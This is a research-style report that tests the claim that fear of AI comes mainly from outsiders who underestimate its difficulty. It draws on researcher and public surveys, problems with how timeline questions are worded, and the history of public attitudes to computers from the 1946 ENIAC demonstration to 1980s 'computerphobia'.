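# Public fear of AI and distance from the technical work

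## The claim and how it can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things people need intelligence to do, such as holding a conversation, writing software or proving theorems. The question of whether people should fear thinking machines has come up repeatedly since the press began describing electronic computers to the public in 1946. People who work in the field have often answered that those who fear AI most are outsiders who do not know how hard it is to make anything work. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, founder of Rethink Robotics, made this argument against fears of destructive robots. According to Motherboard's summary, he said that nobody was close to building an intelligent machine.

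In this report, the outsider claim is that fear of AI comes mainly from people outside the field who underestimate its technical difficulty. A practitioner is anyone who researches or builds AI systems, and the public is everyone else, including well-informed people such as physicists and journalists.

Many practitioners believe something close to the outsider claim. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 671 AI researchers to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Of these, 10.7% answered "almost entirely" and 44% "to a large extent", while only about 16% chose "not much" or "hardly at all". The question did not specify whose concerns, so some respondents may have been thinking of their colleagues' concerns.

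In the survey series, the median researcher has always put at least a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Grace, in an *FAQ* about the surveys, describes a common assumption that nobody who works in AI worries about this existential risk, and writes that the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured if that were true. The outsider claim could still be true despite the survey finding, because it concerns who fears AI more, and why.

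### Four statements in one

The outsider claim packs together four statements, and each can be true or false on its own:

1. Outsiders fear AI more than practitioners do.
2. Outsiders expect powerful AI sooner than practitioners do.
3. They expect it sooner because they underestimate how hard it is to build.
4. Their fear depends on those early dates, so it would shrink if they accepted later ones.

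Testing whether outsiders fear AI more than practitioners do requires asking both groups the same question at about the same time, because a change of wording alone can change the answers. Greater worry among the public about the same harm would support the claim, while equal or greater worry among practitioners would count against it. The answer may well differ from one harm to another.

Testing whether outsiders expect powerful AI sooner than researchers do requires the same kind of paired survey, with one definition of "powerful" and one answer format for everyone. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola et al., 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that put the same questions to 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults about AI systems with subjective experience, the capacity to feel and to perceive the world from a single point of view. The two groups' forecasts did not differ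 significantly, and the median year for a 50% chance of such systems existing was 2050 in both. But 59% of the public agreed that such systems would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without subjective experience, compared with 46% of the researchers. If the same pattern held for powerful AI in general, outsiders would fear it more without expecting it sooner, so their forecasts could not explain the difference in fear.

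Outsiders could give earlier dates than people who do the technical work for reasons other than underestimating the difficulty, so a gap in dates does not establish that they underestimate it. It would be better evidence if outsiders who know more about AI gave later dates, and better still if people gave later dates after learning how the systems work. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) tested the first of these in a survey of 1,026 Swedes. People who rated their own AI knowledge higher gave slightly later dates for superintelligent machines beyond human control (a correlation of 0.14), but there was practically no correlation (0.02) for machines that could do every job as well as people. These results are weak, and self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of actual knowledge.

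Saying that people "underestimate" also presupposes a right answer. Practitioners' forecasts are the obvious comparison, but according to the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), experts have no track record on this kind of prediction. Grace and colleagues also note that their respondents are experts in AI, with no known special skill at forecasting. If practitioners have set their dates too late, outsiders with earlier dates have not underestimated anything. Only comparing the forecasts with what later happens can settle this.

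Testing whether fear depends on early dates would ideally mean changing the date a person believes in and then measuring their worry. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tried something like this with 2,440 US adults, in an experiment summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Some participants read that AI would take over many jobs by 2026, some by 2030 and some by 2060, while a control group got no date. Shorter timelines generally did not raise concern about job loss. Only the 2060 version raised worry significantly, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), perhaps because participants found it more believable. This is evidence against the claim that fear depends on early dates, at least for fears about work. The test is not a strong one, though, because the messages barely changed participants' own estimates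 of when the job losses would come.

Even if all four statements were true, outsiders could still be right to worry, either because practitioners had predicted dates that were too late or because machines that arrive late can also do harm. People can fear a real danger for bad reasons, and the outsider claim is about where the fear comes from.

### Three kinds of distance

"Outsider" can mean a person with little technical knowledge, a person who has hardly used AI systems, or a person with no part or stake in building them. These traits often occur together, but not always. A copywriter may use a chatbot all day and have no idea how it works. A retired professor of machine learning knows how it works but has no stake in it. A sales executive at an AI company has a large stake but may know little more about how it works than the copywriter.

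The three would also affect fear in different ways. People who lack technical knowledge could misjudge how hard a problem is, which is the mechanism behind the outsider claim. People who don't use the systems could lack a sense of how often they fail or how well they work. People with no stake in AI have one less reason to play down its risks. A simple comparison of practitioners with the public mixes all three, so a gap in fear between the groups cannot show that knowledge is responsible.

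Comparisons within one group test the claim better. In *Voices of Freelance Professional Writers on AI* (2025), a survey of freelance writers, AI users and non-users felt about equally threatened by AI, although users viewed its progress significantly more positively. Because writers choose whether to use these tools, the comparison cannot show how using them affects a person.

Surveys also define "experts" differently. Grace and colleagues invited people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), includes policy researchers and economists alongside AI scientists and industry leaders. An economist on that panel may never have built an AI system. Even a survey limited to AI researchers may be skewed, since people who are optimistic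 about a field's potential are more likely to join it.

### Fear, concern, expectation and probability

Fear is an emotion, while concern is a judgment that something deserves attention, which a person can hold calmly. An expectation is a belief about what will happen, and a probability is a numerical estimate of how likely it is. Someone may expect machines to match people within ten years and look forward to it. Someone else may give a disaster a 5% chance and be very concerned, because 5% is a lot when everyone's life is at stake.

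Many surveys use a single question about concern, which makes the answers hard to interpret. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, and 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information. As they acknowledge, a respondent may have found the scenario especially disastrous, especially likely, or both, and the data don't show which.

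A single question about worry doesn't separate how likely people think a harm is from how severe they think it would be. The Centre for the Governance of AI asked about likelihood and impact separately in a survey of the American public. Respondents gave harmful consequences of AI an average likelihood of 45%, close to the 49% they gave weapons of mass destruction, but they rated the impact of AI much lower, at 2.29 compared with 3.04 for the weapons.

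Members of the public may also have no settled view. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, told 80,000 Hours that Pew often offers "not sure" as an answer, and that around a fifth of respondents choose it on some questions. A survey without that option records those people's guesses as opinions.

### How surveys obtain a timeline

A timeline is the date by which a person thinks there is a given chance, usually 50%, that AI will have some ability. Researchers collect timelines in two main ways. In the fixed-probability format, respondents name the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI will have the ability. In the fixed-years format, they give the chance that AI will have it within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years.

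On paper the two are equivalent. Write F(t) for the probability that the ability exists by year t. The fixed-probability format supplies a value of F and collects t, while the fixed-years format supplies t and collects F. A perfectly consistent person would draw the same curve either way. Real respondents do not. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers from the 2023 survey, in which each researcher received one format at random:

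| Chance that machines outdo people at every task | Years away, fixed-probability format (median) | Years away, fixed-years format (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 10 |
| 50% | 20 | 40 |

The choice of question format doubled the predicted wait. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same effect in the first survey of the series, conducted in 2016. Nobody knows which format gives more accurate forecasts, so the survey team weights them equally. It fits a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averages the curves. Adamczewski shows that changing these later steps also changes the result. Using the median instead of the average, and combining the questions about tasks and occupations into one estimate, moves the 50% date from 2047 to 2073 with the same survey answers.

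Surveys of the public often use looser formats. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports Americans' answers to a question that began "If you had to guess, how many years from now" and did not mention probability. It is unclear whether such a guess corresponds to the date by which a respondent thinks the event is 50% likely. Fors Connolly and colleagues first asked Swedes whether a development would ever happen, and then in which range of years. In that survey, 72% said that AI would never do all jobs as well as people.

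People who answer "never" are a problem for any question format. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, provided a box for "never" and left those answers out of their averages, which makes the averages somewhat too early. The Forecasting Research Institute first asks panelists for the chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and then for the year, supposing that this happens. The median expert answers were 80% and 2050. A person who gave those answers would put the chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so that person's overall 50% date is later than 2050.

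A gap of twenty years between experts and the public can therefore come from the questionnaire alone.

### What counts as human-level

Most expert surveys ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning roughly machines that can do most or all human work as well as people. Two definitions are common. Müller and Bostrom define HLMI as a machine that can do the work of most professions "at least as well as a typical human". The surveys that began in 2016 use a stricter definition, under which HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Any machine that meets the stricter definition also meets the first, so a consistent person gives the first an earlier date or the same date. For example, the same person could answer 2040 under the first definition and 2055 under the second without having become more pessimistic.

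Seemingly harmless differences in wording can matter even more. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines could do every task and others when machines could do every occupation. The forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. The survey team calls this 69-year gap surprising and cannot explain it. The Swedish question was about jobs, which may have led people to give later dates.

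AGI usually means something narrower. The Forecasting Research Institute defines it as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

### Why an early date need not mean more fear

The outsider claim moves easily from "they expect it sooner" to "that is why they are afraid". A small calculation shows what the step leaves out. A person's worry about an AI disaster is roughly the chance that a dangerous capability arrives by some date, multiplied by the chance that it does great harm if it arrives. The numbers here are invented:

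| | Capability arrives by 2050 | Great harm if it arrives | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Ben | 20% | 50% | 10% |

Ben expects the capability later than Anna does but worries twice as much, because his harm estimate is 5 times hers while her arrival estimate is only 2.5 times his. In general, the person with the later date worries more whenever their harm estimate is higher by a larger factor than their arrival estimate is lower.

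Dates matter within one person's estimate. If Anna accepted Ben's 20%, her product would fall from 5% to 2%. But that does not show that a difference in fear between two people or groups comes from their dates. Outsiders might give earlier dates than practitioners, yet be more afraid mostly because they give a higher estimate of harm.

Over a longer period the dates matter even less. If Anna and Ben both think the capability is 90% likely by 2100, multiplying by their harm estimates of 10% and 50% gives 9% and 45%, and the whole difference comes from the harm estimates. However, an early arrival might itself make harm more likely by leaving less time to prepare, in which case the date would affect both estimates. Some worries, such as those about false information, do not require human-level machines, so forecasts of HLMI have no bearing on them.

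Müller and Bostrom surveyed participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, most of whom do no technical work, as well as members of the Greek AI association and highly cited AI authors. The three groups gave almost the same median dates for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (2048, 2050 and 2050), but the less technical group was more worried. The philosophy and theory participants gave an average probability of 18% that such intelligence, if it came to exist, would lead to an existential catastrophe, compared with 6% for the Greek researchers and 8% for the cited authors. However, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, the great majority of whom do technical work, gave the earliest date, 2040, and the highest chance of catastrophe, 24%. All four samples were small, between 26 and 72 people, and Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted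 the conferences from which two of the samples came.

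## Press reports and researchers' promises about early computers, 1946 to 1985

Surveys that put the same questions to practitioners and the public are recent. For the first forty years of electronic computing, the evidence is press coverage, researchers' statements and writing, and a handful of opinion surveys. This evidence can still help test the outsider claim. If journalists came up with the idea of thinking machines and researchers tried to correct them, the public's fears began as a misunderstanding among outsiders. But people who expected thinking machines soon were believing what practitioners told them if researchers encouraged the idea.

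### The ENIAC demonstration

ENIAC (the Electronic Numerical Integrator and Computer) was a calculating machine that engineers at the University of Pennsylvania's Moore School built for the US Army during the Second World War. The Army needed firing tables, which tell a gun crew how to aim. Each pairing of gun and shell required 2,000 to 4,000 trajectory calculations, and about 100 people, most of them women with college degrees, did them on desk calculators. In 1942 John Mauchly, a professor at the school, proposed using vacuum tubes for the calculations. The machine was not ready until November 1945, three months after Japan surrendered. The 30-ton machine's first task was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb, as the computer scientist C. Dianne Martin (1995) recounts in *ENIAC*.

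Before journalists had heard of ENIAC, Vannevar Bush at MIT, Howard Aiken at Harvard and George Stibitz at Bell Labs, all leading builders of calculating machines, considered it a waste of public money that was bound to fail. They preferred machines that worked with electrical relays, or the differential analyzer, an older device for solving the same kind of equation. After the war, the War Department decided to make its work on fast calculators public. In Martin's view, a dramatic press conference was a way to answer the doubters and win taxpayers' support for the Moore School's next machine, EDVAC.

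On 14 February 1946, the mathematician Arthur Burks demonstrated ENIAC to reporters at the Moore School, using only arithmetic problems. He told them that he would add 5,000 numbers together, and pressed a button. ENIAC finished in one second, before the reporters had looked up. It then took 20 seconds to calculate the path of a shell that takes 30 seconds to reach its target. The same calculation took a person three days and the differential analyzer 30 minutes.

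Many headlines the next day still called the machine a brain. The Philadelphia Evening Bulletin announced "30-Ton Electronic Brain at U. of P. Thinks Faster than Einstein". Other papers wrote of a "wonder brain", a "magic brain" or a "robot brain". Editors passed over a group photograph of the eight men responsible for the machine and printed pictures of a huge room of wires, switches and lights in which the people looked small.

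Martin studied 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947. She found them in the papers of Mauchly and another computer pioneer, John Atanasoff, among the court records of a lawsuit. Working mostly from the headlines, she sorted the nouns, adjectives and verbs that writers applied to the machine. The recurring nouns were brain, robot, human, calculator and computer, and the recurring qualities were fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious. She gives eleven examples under "calculator or computer" and eight under "brain", but no totals under any heading, so readers cannot tell how common "brain" was. She also had to assume that articles from the inventors' own papers were representative.

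Most of these headlines promised faster science, better weather forecasts or an end to tedious sums. Fear was almost absent, though an article in the Los Alamos Times called ENIAC "a mathematical Frankenstein".

### Who called it a brain

Martin concludes that journalists created the image of an awesome thinking machine and that computer scientists tried to undo it. ENIAC's makers fit this account. The War Department cautioned reporters that the machine did not replace creative thinking. Mauchly told the Baltimore Sun that it would free scientists from the drudgery of long calculations. When a high-school student wrote to him about algebra, he replied that a calculating machine could do only arithmetic, and that bigger and faster machines would make mathematical training more necessary. His co-inventor, J. Presper Eckert, said somebody could have invented ENIAC 10 or 15 years earlier, since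 the parts already existed.

The British mathematician and physicist Douglas Hartree visited Philadelphia to test ENIAC and described it soberly in the journal Nature in October 1946. On 1 November the Times of London ran an article on the machine under the headline "An Electronic Brain". Hartree complained to the editor, and the paper printed his letter the following week under the heading "The 'Electronic Brain': A Misleading Term; No Substitute for Thought". British newspapers kept using the term.

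Also on 1 November, a correspondent in London reported a speech by Lord Mountbatten, an admiral and president of Britain's association of radio engineers. According to *An "Electronic Brain"* (1946), in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, Mountbatten told the engineers' anniversary dinner that an electronic brain would enormously expand the scope of the human one. He said engineers were devising machines that could exercise choice and judgment, and that one of them might even play chess. He called this a revolution of the mind and warned scientists that it gave them formidable responsibilities. Five days later, a government press release introduced the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), a computer that the National Physical Laboratory was planning, as a "New Automatic Brain". The ACE's designer, the mathematician Alan Turing, told a local newspaper, the Surrey Comet, what the machine would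 do. The newspaper's report, in *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, refers to "Britain's new electronic brain".

BBC radio talks are better evidence than newspapers of what scientists wanted the public to hear, because the BBC often commissioned scientists to speak in their own words. Jones (2016), in *Brains, Tortoises, and Octopuses*, read the transcripts of talks from the first decade after the war and found the scientists divided. On 9 November 1946 Sir Charles Darwin, the laboratory's director and a grandson of the naturalist, told listeners that Turing had worked out how far a machine could "imitate the processes of thought". He hoped that the ACE would correspond to a higher level of the brain than the American machines did. A month later Hartree rejected the comparison in his own talk. He granted that a computer could choose its next step according to an earlier result, which he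 called a limited amount of judgement. But he said the machine's independence was an illusion, because the programmer had to work out every possible course in advance.

Hartree and Turing spoke in a BBC series on computers in 1951. Hartree said that a computer follows its instructions "literally and blindly". Turing replied that people can give a machine orders without knowing what those orders will lead to. He accepted that no existing program deserved to be called a brain, but argued that if the brain is a kind of machine, a suitably programmed computer would behave like a brain.

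Turing also told his listeners that machines might one day surpass people in intelligence. He thought that if this happened at all, it would almost certainly be within the next thousand years, and that it "can give us anxiety". His remark is some evidence against the outsider claim, because he designed computers and still worried about a danger that he placed up to a thousand years away.

Turing wanted to change public opinion about machines as well as inform it. In a 1950 paper he predicted that in about fifty years a computer would converse so well that an average questioner would fail to identify it at least 30% of the time after five minutes. He added that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, notes that Turing described some of his arguments as "recitations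 tending to produce belief", and takes this as a sign that he knew he was making propaganda.

This makes Turing an odd example for Martin, who counts him among the scientists trying to calm the press. She relies on a newspaper article of November 1946 that attributes to him the claim that the fashion for decrying human reason "leads straight to Nazism". Gonçalves, in *Lady Lovelace's Objection*, contrasts that phrase with Turing's position in his dispute with Hartree, which suggests that the words were Hartree's.

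Other researchers promised more than they delivered. In February 1948 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter told radio listeners about a mechanical tortoise he was about to build. According to Jones, Walter said that it would moan in cold, damp weather, come out in the evening to sit by the fire, prefer women to men and give intruders electric shocks. The tortoises he made steered towards a light, turned away when they got close and worked themselves free of obstacles. They were remarkable for such simple devices, but none could do most of what he had described.

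Jones found one BBC speaker who raised the social consequences of computers, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. Wiener was a founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In April 1951, before most offices had a computer, he predicted that the price of a computer would fall to a few hundred pounds, about the cost of employing a labourer. He thought it unsafe for a society if a few factory owners made quick fortunes while their former workers had no jobs.

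### The researchers' share in the idea

In *Imagining the thinking machine*, the media scholars Natale and Ballatore dispute Martin's account, arguing that she overlooks how strongly technologists themselves believed in the thinking machine. They studied Scientific American in the United States and New Scientist in Britain, which had many readers among scientists and engineers and in which researchers wrote for a wider audience. They took 1,240 articles from 1950 to 1975 from the index of the American magazine and about 600 from that of the British one, then closely read the 100 or so most relevant articles from each.

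They found that writers constantly described machines in words borrowed from the study of people and animals. Walter suggested in 1950 that computer designers had unknowingly copied their own brains. The mathematician John Kemeny wrote in 1955 that there was no conclusive evidence of an essential gap between a person and a machine. In 1971 New Scientist ran the headline "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling" over a report on a robot with a sense of touch.

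Writers also tended to respond to present failures by predicting future successes. In 1964, one contributor was confident that within twenty years a single computer would control road traffic in the busier parts of cities. A 1960 article offered hope of a cure for cancer, on the grounds that cancer could be defined as an error in a feedback system. Donald Michie, who directed the Department of Machine Intelligence at Edinburgh University, was more careful. In 1972 he admitted that no single technique would work magic, but he thought good methods for representing knowledge of chess could have great consequences.

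These examples show that AI researchers and scientists in other fields spread the idea, often under their own names, but not how much of this the AI researchers did. Natale and Ballatore describe patterns without counting how many articles came from people who worked on AI, and Walter was a brain researcher and Kemeny a mathematician. Magazines for scientists are also weak evidence of what readers of daily newspapers believed.

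Both magazines also published objections to AI throughout the period. In 1951 the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as the brain would need a skyscraper to house it and the power of Niagara to run it. Natale and Ballatore argue that such disputes helped the idea of AI survive by keeping it in public view. They compare AI with parapsychology (the study of supposed psychic powers), which believers and sceptics sustain by arguing. This claim is hard to test, because if praise and criticism both strengthen a belief, no mixture of articles could count as evidence against the claim.

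The two accounts are more compatible than either suggests, because they are largely about different people. ENIAC's makers had built a machine for arithmetic and described it accurately. The 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College is usually taken as the start of AI as a field. The researchers there wanted machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves, so they had good reason to talk about thinking.

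### Forecasts with a date

Dated forecasts are a firmer test of who raised expectations, since each one has an author and a deadline.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Due by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing | 1950 | Computers that an average questioner fails to identify at least 30% of the time after five minutes of conversation | About 2000 |
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | 1957 | A computer as world chess champion, and a computer that discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 |
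| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines able to do any work that a man can do | 1985 |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | The problem of creating artificial intelligence "substantially solved" | Within a generation |

These forecasters all worked on AI themselves. Simon and Newell had written one of the first programs that could prove theorems in logic, and Minsky headed the AI laboratory at MIT. Their forecasts appeared in their own lectures, papers and books, so journalists were not the source. *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, in American Heritage magazine, quotes the forecasts for 1985 and for "a generation", and also a remark by Minsky that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets".

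In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky later denied having said it. If his denial is true, the journalist exaggerated, as one would expect from Martin's account.

Computers were supposed to hold the world chess title by 1967, but in 1973 New Scientist reported that they were still a long way from beating an international master. IBM's Deep Blue did not win a match against the reigning world champion until 1997. Machines were also supposed to be able to do all the work that people do by 1985, but none could. By 1982 Minsky was calling the AI problem one of the hardest that science had ever taken on.

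Early successes help explain the confidence. Arthur Samuel at IBM began work in 1952 on a program that learned to play checkers, and other researchers soon had programs for chess and logic. However, a method that works on a small problem can fail on a slightly larger one. If each chess position allows about 30 moves, a program must examine 900 positions to look two moves ahead and about 656 billion to look eight moves ahead. Simon and Newell understood this and wrote programs that searched selectively, but they underestimated how much knowledge a program would need to choose the right moves.

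These researchers had practical experience and still set their dates too early, so the people who underestimated the difficulty were insiders. But the evidence is thin because it consists of a few men's boldest statements, which people remember partly because they proved wrong. More cautious researchers left fewer lines worth quoting, and nobody compared large collections of expert and non-expert predictions until later.

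During these decades, people who predicted that human-level machines would arrive soon also showed little sign of fear, and their predictions were more often boasts than warnings. Minsky's line about pets was a joke, and Simon expected automation to make society richer.

### Critics near and far

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, became alarmed for a different reason. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that carried on a typed conversation. It searched each sentence for keywords and chose the highest-ranked one. It then matched the sentence to a pattern and put some of its words into a ready-made reply, with changes such as "my" to "your". If somebody typed that they were very unhappy these days, ELIZA could ask how long they had been very unhappy these days. When it found no keyword, it made a neutral remark or returned to something the person had said earlier. The best-known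 set of rules, called DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns patients' statements back into questions. This role suited a program with no information about the world, because such a therapist does not need to show any knowledge.

*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that Weizenbaum had not intended ELIZA as a chatbot. In his 1966 paper he remarked that a program's magic crumbles once somebody explains how it works, but he found that this was not true for ELIZA's users. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists thought that programs like it could treat patients. Weizenbaum had more doubts about the technology he had made than its users did, a pattern that is part of what the sociologist Donald MacKenzie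 later called the certainty trough.

Weizenbaum worried that people would hand over to computers decisions that call for human judgment, even if machines never became intelligent. He was afraid because he knew how little ELIZA understood and saw how readily people trusted it. His case counts against the claim that fear of AI comes from distance from the technical work.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, criticised his own field's promises. In a 1976 essay, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, he complained that programmers fooled themselves by giving parts of their programs names such as "understand". He suggested calling such a part "G0034" and seeing whether its author could still persuade anyone that it understood something. He feared that AI would disappoint its backers, and at a conference in 1984 he described a deep unease among experienced researchers, who worried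 that expectations of AI had risen too high and would end in disaster for the field.

Critics outside AI also thought researchers were too optimistic. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared the field to alchemy in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. He argued that human intelligence depends on having a body and living in a situation, and that rules and symbols cannot capture this. According to Natale and Ballatore, the AI community ostracised him. The applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the field for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973 and concluded that discoveries in every part of it had fallen short of the major impact researchers had promised. He blamed much of this on how quickly the number of possibilities a program must consider increases as a problem grows.

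Dreyfus and Lighthill were outsiders who thought AI was harder than its practitioners did, and they were right about the forecasts for 1967 and 1985. But they were skilled scholars who had studied the subject, so we can infer little about the general public from them.

### What the public felt

In the early 1950s most Americans knew computers only from the news and entertainment. CBS used UNIVAC, a commercial computer, in its coverage of the 1952 presidential election. Sig Mickelson, the network's director of news, later wrote that CBS decided to "humanise" the machine to avoid putting off viewers who might not be ready for so much high technology. With about 5% of the votes in, UNIVAC predicted a landslide for Dwight Eisenhower, although pollsters had forecast a close race. Its programmers suspected a mistake and held the result back for two hours. The prediction was within four electoral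 votes of the final count.

Workers feared that computers would take their jobs. Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains* describes the research of the historian Charles Yood, who found cartoons, magazine articles and press releases about computers in IBM's archives. Before buying a computer, companies often sent experts to ask employees about the routine parts of their jobs, which made employees suspect they would be replaced. Managers promised that nobody would lose their job, but few employees believed them. In the 1957 film *Desk Set*, a computer fires an entire research department and the head of the television network.

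The business-machine industry responded with a large publicity campaign, including testimony before Congress, to dispel the idea that the electronic brain destroyed jobs. A 1961 study by the Bureau of Labor Statistics seemed to support the industry. In 20 companies that had installed a large computer, 2,800 employees were affected and nine of them, about 0.3%, were laid off. Yood considers the figure somewhat misleading. Some companies moved staff to other departments and relied on marriage and pregnancy to reduce the number of women they employed. A count of layoffs omits jobs that disappear when people leave and are not replaced, so the workers' fear was more reasonable than it appears from the layoff rate.

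The industry was now trying to solve a problem it had helped to create. Consultants had told executives that the new machines would rival and even surpass people at many business tasks. By the late 1950s, computers had clearly not brought the gains salesmen had promised, and most companies were using them for simple work such as payroll.

Robert Lee carried out an early systematic survey of American attitudes to computers in 1963. He asked people how far they agreed with a list of statements, then grouped the statements that people tended to answer alike. *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* (Noble and O'Connor, 1986) summarises the result as two independent beliefs, meaning that people who held one were neither more nor less likely to hold the other. The first was that the computer is a beneficial tool that serves human purposes, for example by improving life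 for the average person. The second was that it is an awesome, fairly autonomous thinking machine. Typical statements of the second belief were that computers can think like a human being, that there is no limit to what they can do, and that "electronic brain machines are kind of strange and frightening".

Martin attributes the second belief Lee found to the press because it closely matches the headlines of the previous 17 years. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Lee's questionnaire itself used the phrase "electronic brain machines", so respondents could agree with it without already holding the idea. No survey from before February 1946 exists for comparison, and by 1963 the public had also heard from Simon, Newell and the computer salesmen.

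Some scientists who used computers feared that scientific thinking and the beauty of science would suffer, according to a survey by Robert Spinrad of Brookhaven National Laboratory, reported in *The computer and you* (Spinrad, 1965). The heaviest users were the most certain that they would use computers more in the future.

In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS), a body of computing professionals, and Time magazine surveyed a national sample. Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson (1987), in *Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies*, report that just over half thought computers were dehumanising people and making them too dependent, but a larger share believed that computers would improve life.

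The magazine Creative Computing asked some of the same questions in 1975. *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (Ahl, 1976) reports answers collected between February and July from 843 people in the United States and Germany. About a third had some training or experience with computers. Most respondents were optimistic. Among the adults, 87% agreed that computers would improve education and 79% that they would improve health care. Only 37% agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number. Creative Computing pointed out that this was down from 54% in the AFIPS and Time survey.

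Young people were warier than adults. According to the full table in Creative Computing, 63% of adults but only 40% of young people thought that computers would create as many jobs as they eliminated. About 78% of adults and 54% of young people expected computers to improve health care. Some schools already had computers while these young people were growing up, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for their doubts.

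Creative Computing printed the questionnaire for its own readers, who were unusually interested in computers, so the survey is not a reliable guide to the general public. The apparent fall in worry since 1971 may only reflect who answered. The figures in Ahl's text also conflict with those in the table. The text describes 36% of respondents as young people and students, while the table lists 543 young people and 300 adults, or 64% young. The text also gives higher levels of agreement on jobs than the table does.

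By the end of the 1970s, privacy had become a major concern. In a national survey by the pollster Louis Harris, which The Christian Science Monitor covered in *US weighs computers* in January 1980, 60% of Americans said computers had improved the quality of life. Slightly more than half saw them as a threat to privacy, and 80% believed they made it easier to obtain confidential information improperly. Many people must have both valued computers and worried about them.

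*A survey of attitudes toward computers* (Morrison, 1983) repeated Lee's approach in Australia and suggested that attitudes had become more negative. It found much concern that computers would take jobs, dehumanise people and control their lives. In Lee's data, the "beneficial tool" belief had accounted for the largest share of the differences between respondents. In Morrison's, these negative attitudes did, along with doubts about the machines' reliability. But Noble and O'Connor note that Morrison's respondents were all students at the University of New England in New South Wales. The comparison therefore mixes a change of decade with a change of country and age group. Also, the attitudes that account for the largest share of the differences are the ones people disagree about most, not necessarily the ones most people hold.

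Worry about jobs lasted well beyond the 1980s. Between 1983 and 2003, the US National Science Foundation asked Americans eight times whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) later asked the same question about automation and AI, and about as many people disagreed that they would as before.

### "Computerphobia"

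Personal computers reached homes and offices in the early 1980s, and "computerphobia", a new word for unease about them, spread at the same time. It was "suddenly everywhere", according to an article that ArtsJournal excerpted: in magazines and newspapers, training manuals, psychology studies and advertisements. Calling a range of worries a phobia made them a condition of the person who had them, and the natural treatment for a phobia is exposure. William Chace, a Stanford English professor who had recently started to use an IBM personal computer, gave an example of such a cure in *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* (1984). He told an audience of alumni that their anxieties were baseless and their ignorance great. He had found the machine more capable than he had believed, but also more limited and less awesome.

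The reassurance that a computer can only do what people tell it to do, which Hartree had given in 1951, was still common, but some enthusiasts rejected it. An article in Creative Computing's 1977 anthology called it the "stupid computer myth" and argued that it limited people's thinking about what computers could do.

In 1984, Reese and colleagues interviewed 1,076 adults in Texas by telephone about new communication technologies, including home computers and interactive cable television. People with more education were more likely to expect that ordinary households could afford the technology and that it would benefit all parts of society. But education made no measurable difference to the worry that the government would use the technology to invade people's privacy, which 52% of respondents shared. If unease came mostly from ignorance, better-educated people should have worried less. General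 education is only a rough measure of how well people understand computers, but a worry about privacy does not obviously rest on a technical mistake.

Using one computer system did not settle people's view of computers in general either. In 1984 Noble and O'Connor questioned 271 users of a new computerised library catalogue at the University of New England. Almost all of them (95.6%) accepted the catalogue, but the users varied widely in how much they distrusted computers. The most distrustful used other computer terminals less often, which could mean that use reduces distrust or that distrustful people stay away. Noble and O'Connor recommended a closer look at computer literacy programmes for these reluctant users. They thought something similar might help the keenest users, whom they called "naive" enthusiasts because they had yet to find out what the catalogue could actually do.

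## Theories of how closeness to a technology affects belief in it, 1985 to 2003

By the time of the library survey, several social scientists were studying how a person's distance from technical work affects what they believe about it. They studied physicists, missile engineers, transplant surgeons and sheep farmers. None set out to explain fear of AI, so applying their work to it is an extrapolation.

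### Distance lends enchantment

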